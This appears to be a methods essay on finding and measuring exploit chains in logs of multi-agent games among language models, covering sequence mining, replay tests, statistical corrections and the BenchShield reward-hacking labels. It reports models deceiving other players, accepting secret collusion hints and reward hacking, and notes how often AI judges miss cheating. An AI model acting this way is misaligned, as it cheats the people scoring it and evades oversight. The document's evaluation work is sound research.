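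A prompt can specify a goal, a general approach or the exact steps of a chain. The simplest way to judge emergence is to compare each step with the instructions, since only what they don't specify can be emergent. In Clocktower, the rules give the evil team a reason to lie, so lying alone is hardly emergent. Sacrificing the Baron to make the Demon look honest could be emergent if no prompt suggested it. The negotiating agent whose prompt told it to trick counterparts into revealing their positions was following instructions.

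Evaluators therefore need to publish their prompts. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes another arena for the same game, which essentially shows each model the state of the game and asks what it would like to do. A multi-step deception in response to such a prompt is much better evidence of emergence than the same deception from a model whose prompt included a guide to deceiving the town.

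A prompt can also cause a behaviour without requesting it. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints in 14% of offers instead of 100%, although it still always accepted the channel. The original instruction encouraged collusion but did not mention it, so the resulting collusion can still be emergent. These cases are among the most important to find, because a developer who asks only for a high score may not expect players to cheat to get it.

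It is harder to rule out that someone demonstrated the behaviour. The hide-and-seek networks learned only from their own games, but language models are trained on human writing. That writing almost certainly includes advice on Mafia and similar games, where people also sacrifice teammates to gain trust, so GPT-6 Astra may have adapted a known tactic instead of inventing one. For language models, "unprompted" is usually a safer description than "emergent", unless the game is so new that no training text could have described the tactic.

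## Finding exploit chains in game records and measuring them

Reading transcripts can turn up an exploit chain, as it did in Blood on the Clocktower, but nobody can read tens of thousands of games, and readers tend to notice the chains that make good stories. A more systematic search has five steps:

1. Log every state and action, along with the settings and random numbers needed to restore any position.
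2. Code each log as a sequence of events, such as "proposes a treaty" or "moves troops off the border".
3. Search some of the games for ordered sequences that recur and go with higher scores.
4. Test the promising sequences on games that the search did not use.
5. Return to the positions where a surviving sequence occurred, replace one step and play on, to see whether that step caused the gain.

The first four steps can show only that a sequence and a high score tend to occur together, so the fifth tests whether the sequence causes the high score.

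### From logs to events

*Agent Island* (2026) thoroughly logs games in which language models make public pitches, exchange private messages and vote one another out. The published logs cover 999 games between 49 models and include every round's events, the private messages, the reasons given for votes and, where the provider exposes it, the models' reasoning. The May 2026 release left out the software that runs the games, so outsiders could search the records for sequences but could not replay a position.

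Replaying requires an exact copy of the position. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reruns every recorded action from the start and continues only if each observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. Language models make this harder because a model hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Shah's software therefore stores the model's original outputs and reports how often a rerun produces the same action.

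The next step is to turn the log into events. *Clustering Player Strategies from Variable-Length Game Logs in Dominion* (2018) distinguishes two ways of coding a game, as a sequence of decisions or as a sequence of game states. Describing an exploit chain usually takes both, because the same decision can mean different things in different situations. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) pairs a player's move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the outcome of the previous round. Four possible outcomes and two moves make eight kinds of event, so defecting after mutual cooperation is a different event from defecting in reply to a defection.

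In larger games, almost no state occurs twice, so similar states have to share a code. *SAT-RTS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 404,000 states from 8,100 simulated StarCraft II battles. It matched up the units in each pair of states, measured how far apart the matched units were and how much their health differed, and grouped states whose differences fell within a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, no sequence recurs, and if it is too loose, quite different situations get the same code. The analyst should settle the coding before looking at who won, because adjusting the codes until a pattern predicts winning amounts to testing many patterns and reporting one.

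### Four ways to search

| Method | What it reports | Can it find an unknown chain? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counter | How often a named event or sequence occurs | No | Someone must already suspect the chain |
| Sequence mining | Ordered sequences that recur | Yes, if the coding captures its steps | Many finds are due to chance |
| Strategy classifier | Which known strategy a record most resembles | No | It fits new behaviour into old classes |
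| Language-model judge | Suspicious episodes, described in words | Yes | Misses and false alarms |

Event counters take little effort to run and are easy to check. A simple count, for example, showed that paired players at Liar's Bar challenged each other less often. Counters are most useful when the evaluator already knows of a chain and wants to see whether it spreads to other policies or persists after a repair.

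Sequence mining finds sequences that nobody has named in advance. Bai and colleagues listed every run of consecutive actions that occurred above a minimum frequency, merged shorter runs into longer ones that contained them, and used written rules to label the results as tactics. Sixteen years earlier, *Analysing the behaviour of robot teams through relational sequential pattern mining* (2010) mined logs of simulated robot football in a similar way to compare two teams.

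Searching only for consecutive actions would miss many exploit chains, because ordinary moves often come between the steps. Allowing gaps solves this but creates far more candidates. A game of 40 events contains 38 runs of three consecutive events and 9,880 ordered triples with gaps allowed. Requiring a minimum frequency keeps the number manageable but can discard a chain that is rare and nearly always wins. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) warns that the patterns lost this way can be the most significant.

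Mining also doesn't identify causes. Bai and colleagues found that certain opening moves were correlated with certain kinds of battle and wrote that this "reveals a causal link". The link may be causal, but the same correlation would appear if a better-trained policy preferred one opening and also fought better afterwards.

Strategy classifiers start from known strategies instead. Huynh and colleagues generated synthetic matches between players that followed one of four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. They trained several classifiers to recognise the strategy from the moves. When 5% of the moves were random errors, the best classifier, a neural network that processes the rounds in order, identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time. They applied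 it to ten-round matches between language models of the GPT-4o generation and concentrated on records where it gave one strategy a probability above 90%.

The 94% comes from synthetic matches, in which one of the four answers is always correct. A language model may play a strategy that isn't among the four. Suppose its partner always cooperates, and the model cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth. This betrayal looks like a cooperative strategy with one slip, and a 5% error rate produces exactly one slip in 32% of ten-round matches. The classifier could therefore treat the only profitable step as noise. Ten rounds may also be too few to tell the strategies apart, since three of the four play identically if both sides keep cooperating. Huynh and colleagues dealt with this by adding rules that list every strategy consistent with a record. They also suggest that the low-confidence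 records may contain new behaviour, so a search for exploit chains should probably begin with those.

A language-model judge works without a list of events or strategies and can describe an exploit chain that nobody has thought of, but its accuracy is less certain. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks on which the best judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Newer models do much better on a related task. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the records of 62 failed office tasks and asked each to replace a single action. When the original agent continued from the best model's replacements, it succeeded in 55.8% of replays. However, agreement among judges is a poor substitute for a replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose on 87% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model, but ranked only eighth by how well its replacements worked.

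Judges also need more than a transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the task, transcript and result from each of forty AI agent runs and asked whether the agent had cheated. Claude was right 36% of the time, worse than guessing. On a different set of runs, a system that also used records from the evaluation software was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict. In a game, the judge should also see the full state, including hidden cards and private messages. Its reports are still best treated as possible exploits to test.

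### Labelling exploits by hand

Checking any of these methods requires some records in which people have already marked the exploits. *BenchShield* (September 2026) offers a careful way to do this. It comes from single-agent testing, where an agent works alone on computer tasks, and it concerns reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing the task as intended.

Zheng and colleagues labelled 456 runs. Whoever contributed a run proposed a label, and three annotators then reviewed it independently under the same written rules before the team settled any disagreements. They divided each run that contained reward hacking into exploit episodes and recorded for each episode:

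- the main weakness that the agent used, and any further links in causal order
- the first enabling condition, meaning the earliest observable fact that made the exploit possible
- when the agent scouted, prepared, first tried the exploit and first succeeded, and when the exploit affected the outcome

Annotators count repeated attempts by the same route as one episode and independent routes as separate episodes. The enabling condition is a fact about the environment, so annotators can apply the scheme without deciding what the agent intended.

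They found 419 episodes in 314 of the runs. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success 76%, so an annotator who read only the beginning and the end would miss much of what happened. The enabling condition fitted none of the predefined classes in 43% of cases, which suggests that any such list needs room for new entries. Only 110 of the episodes were multi-step chains, in which the agent entered through one link and reached the outcome through another.

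The 314 runs make up 69% of the 456, but that is not the rate of reward hacking among the more than 31,000 public runs from which Zheng and colleagues drew. Only 73 of the labelled runs came from two large collections, which hold 31,482 runs between them. The other 383 came from checks by the maintainers of a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. The sample also includes only runs with complete records, and people elicited some of the exploits on purpose. Of the 73 runs from the two large collections, 62 contained reward hacking. The rate in those collections is therefore at least 0.2% (62 of 31,482), and it could be far higher because the rest of the runs have no such labels. Labelling 456 runs drawn at random would have given the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

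To use this scheme for games, annotators would also have to record which agent took each step and whose weakness it exploited. *BenchShield* treats several roles as one agent unless the task description separates them.

### Why most finds may be false

A search that tests many sequences will find some that go with winning by luck alone. Suppose 1,000 candidate sequences are all useless, and an analyst tests each at the 5% level. On average,

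1,000 × 0.05 = 50

of them will pass. If the search also includes 20 real chains and detects them all, 50 of its 70 finds are false. Hämäläinen and Webb give the same calculation for 100,000 useless patterns, of which about 5,000 would pass.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk among the tests, as for many pairs of policies in a tournament. With 1,000 candidates, each must pass at the 0.005% level. The count must include every sequence the search could have returned, not just those that looked promising, and 20 kinds of event already give 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step sequences. Such a strict test will miss many real chains. Hämäläinen and Webb note that exploratory work often limits the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false finds among all finds. This is reasonable here because a replay test can still weed out the false ones.

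Another remedy is a permutation test, as used in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015). The analyst shuffles the results among the games, leaves the sequences unchanged, and repeats the whole search. After many shuffles, the strongest patterns from each one show how strong a pattern chance alone can produce. The test also accounts for overlap between candidates, which often share two of their three steps and tend to pass or fail together. In a tournament, the analyst should shuffle results only among games between the same policies in the same seats. Otherwise, every habit of a strong policy will look like a reason for winning.

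Testing candidate chains on held-out games allows a less severe correction. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes this as an alternative to correcting the original search. In the example above, the analyst would search half of the games and test the 70 chains found there on the other half. At the 5% level, only two or three of the 50 false ones should pass again. A Bonferroni correction at this stage would cover only 70 tests. The split must keep whole matches together, and if the chain is supposed to work on unfamiliar opponents, the held-out games should include some.

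### A replay test, worked through

Suppose an analyst tests ten candidate chains on 200 held-out games. One of them, a three-step chain, appears in 30 games. The player using it wins 24 of those 30 games (80%), compared with 85 of the other 170 (50%). The difference has a p-value of about 0.002, which is convincing when only ten candidates were tested. A search through 1,000 useless sequences, however, would turn up two or three with p-values this low by chance.

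The analyst restores each of the 30 positions just before the middle step, replaces that step with another move, and plays the game to the end 100 times. The player wins 55% of these 3,000 replays.

The estimated effect of the middle step is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. The original 30-point gap compares different games, and a player may get the chance to use the chain mainly in games that are already going well. The replays start from the same 30 positions, so they keep that advantage and change only the step and what follows from it. The remaining 5 points (55% − 50%) are an estimate of how much better these positions were to begin with.

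To compute the interval, the analyst should take the difference between the original result and the replay win rate for each of the 30 positions, then bootstrap the positions, keeping each one's replays together. Treating the 3,000 replays as independent games would give the 55% a margin of error of about 2 points, which is too small because they come from only 30 positions. The 80% is also uncertain because it comes from 30 single games. The bootstrapped 95% interval would run from roughly 10 to 40 points, so the middle step very probably helps, but the interval is too wide to show whether it helps a little or a lot.

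The comparison also needs a control, in which the analyst replays the same positions with the original middle step, because the 30 games were selected for the player having completed the chain. If the third step depended partly on luck or on the opponent's reply, it happened in all 30 games but will not happen in every replay. If the controls win 76%, the effect of the step is 76 − 55 = 21 points, and the other 4 points came from the selection.

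As a control, Canale and Soulis restarted failed office tasks at a random step and repeated the agent's own action. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. They subtract this spontaneous recovery from every score and bootstrap over tasks instead of single replays.

A control also narrows the interval, because each position now has two win rates, each based on 100 replays. If the true effect varies between positions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is about ±8 points. Playing 1,000 replays per position would reduce the margin only to about ±7.5 points, while using 120 positions would halve it.

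### What to replace a step with

The choice of replacement move affects whether a step looks necessary. A random legal move would be a blunder in most chess positions, so almost any step would look necessary. It is better to use the move the policy ranks highest, excluding the original.

Shah's basic test instead lets the policy choose again freely. If it picks the original move nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the replays change, and an effect of 25 points would show up as 2.5. This test measures how much the outcome depended on the luck of that choice, not how much the move was worth.

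Replaying from an early step also makes the policy choose again at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah addresses this by placing the cause at the latest step where choosing again still changes the result. A control set of replays that keeps the original move addresses the problem more directly, because the policy then makes the later choices again in both sets.

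The player may also resume the chain a turn later. If half of the altered replays still complete it, the test underestimates the chain's effect. A second test could bar the move for several turns.

Using the same shuffled deck or dice in both sets of replays reduces the noise. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this old idea from simulation to the training of language-model agents. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.6, 60% fewer replays give the same precision. Shah notes that this is difficult with language models because their inputs soon differ between the two versions.

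### Measures of a chain

Six measures describe a chain well enough to compare it with others. The last column of the table gives each measure's status in multi-agent games. Measures marked "proposal" come from the definition of an exploit chain rather than from established practice, though researchers may have used similar measures under other names.

| Measure | Definition | Status in multi-agent games |
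|---|---|---|
| Frequency per opportunity | Completed chains divided by the occasions on which the first step was possible | Event counts are common; dividing by opportunities is a proposal |
| Length | Number of steps that the gain depends on | Proposal |
| Gain | Average score with the chain minus average score from the same positions without it | Proposal; researchers have tested replays with a control on single agents |
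| Necessity of a step | Loss of gain when only that step changes | Proposal, as for gain |
| Share of opponents affected | Share of the adequately tested opponents against whom the chain gains | Proposal |
| First appearance | Earliest saved version of the policy that uses the chain regularly | Tried in similar form for the hide-and-seek strategies |

Frequency per opportunity measures how often a policy uses a chain when it has the chance. The chain in the example appeared in 15% of the 200 games, but if its first step was possible in only 60 of them, the policy used it in half of the games where it could. Frequency per game is still useful for judging a chain's effect on a ranking. A chain that adds 25 points to the win rate in 15% of games adds 3.75 points overall, which is enough to decide a close contest.

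An exploit chain's length depends on how events are coded, since climbing a ramp could count as one event or three. Lengths are comparable only between chains that use the same codes.

The steps' necessities need not add up to the chain's gain. If a chain is worth 25 points and needs all three of its steps, replacing any one of them loses the full 25, so the three losses total 75. To divide the credit, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. Here each step would get 8.3 points. In an artificial test where two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was irrelevant, Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total close to the true value of 0.91. The undivided loss is still the right figure for deciding whether a step belongs in the chain, unless two steps are interchangeable. Replacing either of those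 alone may not reduce the gain, so the analyst has to replace both.

The share of opponents affected should leave out opponents who never gave the policy an opportunity to start the chain. If a chain works against 6 of 20 opponents, fails against 4 and never starts against the other 10, the share is 6 out of 10. The 10 left out may be immune, or their games may have gone differently.

Finding when a chain first appears requires many games with each saved version. If a version uses the chain in 1% of its opportunities, an analyst who observes 100 opportunities has a 37% chance of seeing no example. With 300 opportunities, that chance falls to 5%. Even a clear first example may be an accident, so it is more informative to report the two saved versions between which the chain's frequency first passes a stated level. If the developers of a commercial language model don't release its intermediate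 versions, outsiders can compare only the published ones.

### Chains that need a partner

Some chains need two or more agents, as when one player bluffs and its partner agrees not to challenge. To test whether the gain depends on something the partners share, the analyst replaces one of them with a policy developed separately and keeps the seats, cards and opponents the same.

A score may drop after the swap just because the new partner is a weaker player, so the drop alone doesn't show that the original pair benefited from being matched. Suppose two copies of policy A gain 40 points together against the rest of the table, two copies of B gain 20, and a mixed pair gains 15. If only individual skill mattered and its effects added up, the mixed pair should gain about 30, halfway between the two matched pairs. The 15-point shortfall estimates what the matched pairs gain from being matched.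 Repeating the calculation with each pair's chain completion rate would show whether the chain accounts for the loss.

If the chain still works with the new partner, either one agent carries out most of it or a new partner can easily guess its own part. Several replacement partners are better than one, and for language models they should come from different developers, because a second copy of the same model with a new prompt may share the convention being tested.

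Replacing the partner for the whole game changes all of the partner's actions. To test a single step, the analyst can restore the position just before the partner's part in the chain and change only that action. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does something similar to train cooperative teams of language models, sampling several alternatives for one agent at one turn and playing each through to the final reward. It also mentions work that measures the value of a message by rerunning the task without it, which would suit a chain that depends on a private agreement. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, considers such rerun tests the closest available approximation of a single event's contribution.

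*MACIE* (2025) comes closer to full partner replacement. It replaces one agent's actions with those of a simple baseline policy for a whole episode, while the other agents respond as they normally would. It repeats this with different baseline actions and averages the outcomes. This shows how much the agent contributes, but the baseline may play too badly to show whether a competent stranger could replace the agent. Swapping in competent strangers is routine in cross-play research on cooperative games, but using these swaps to test exploit chains is a proposal.
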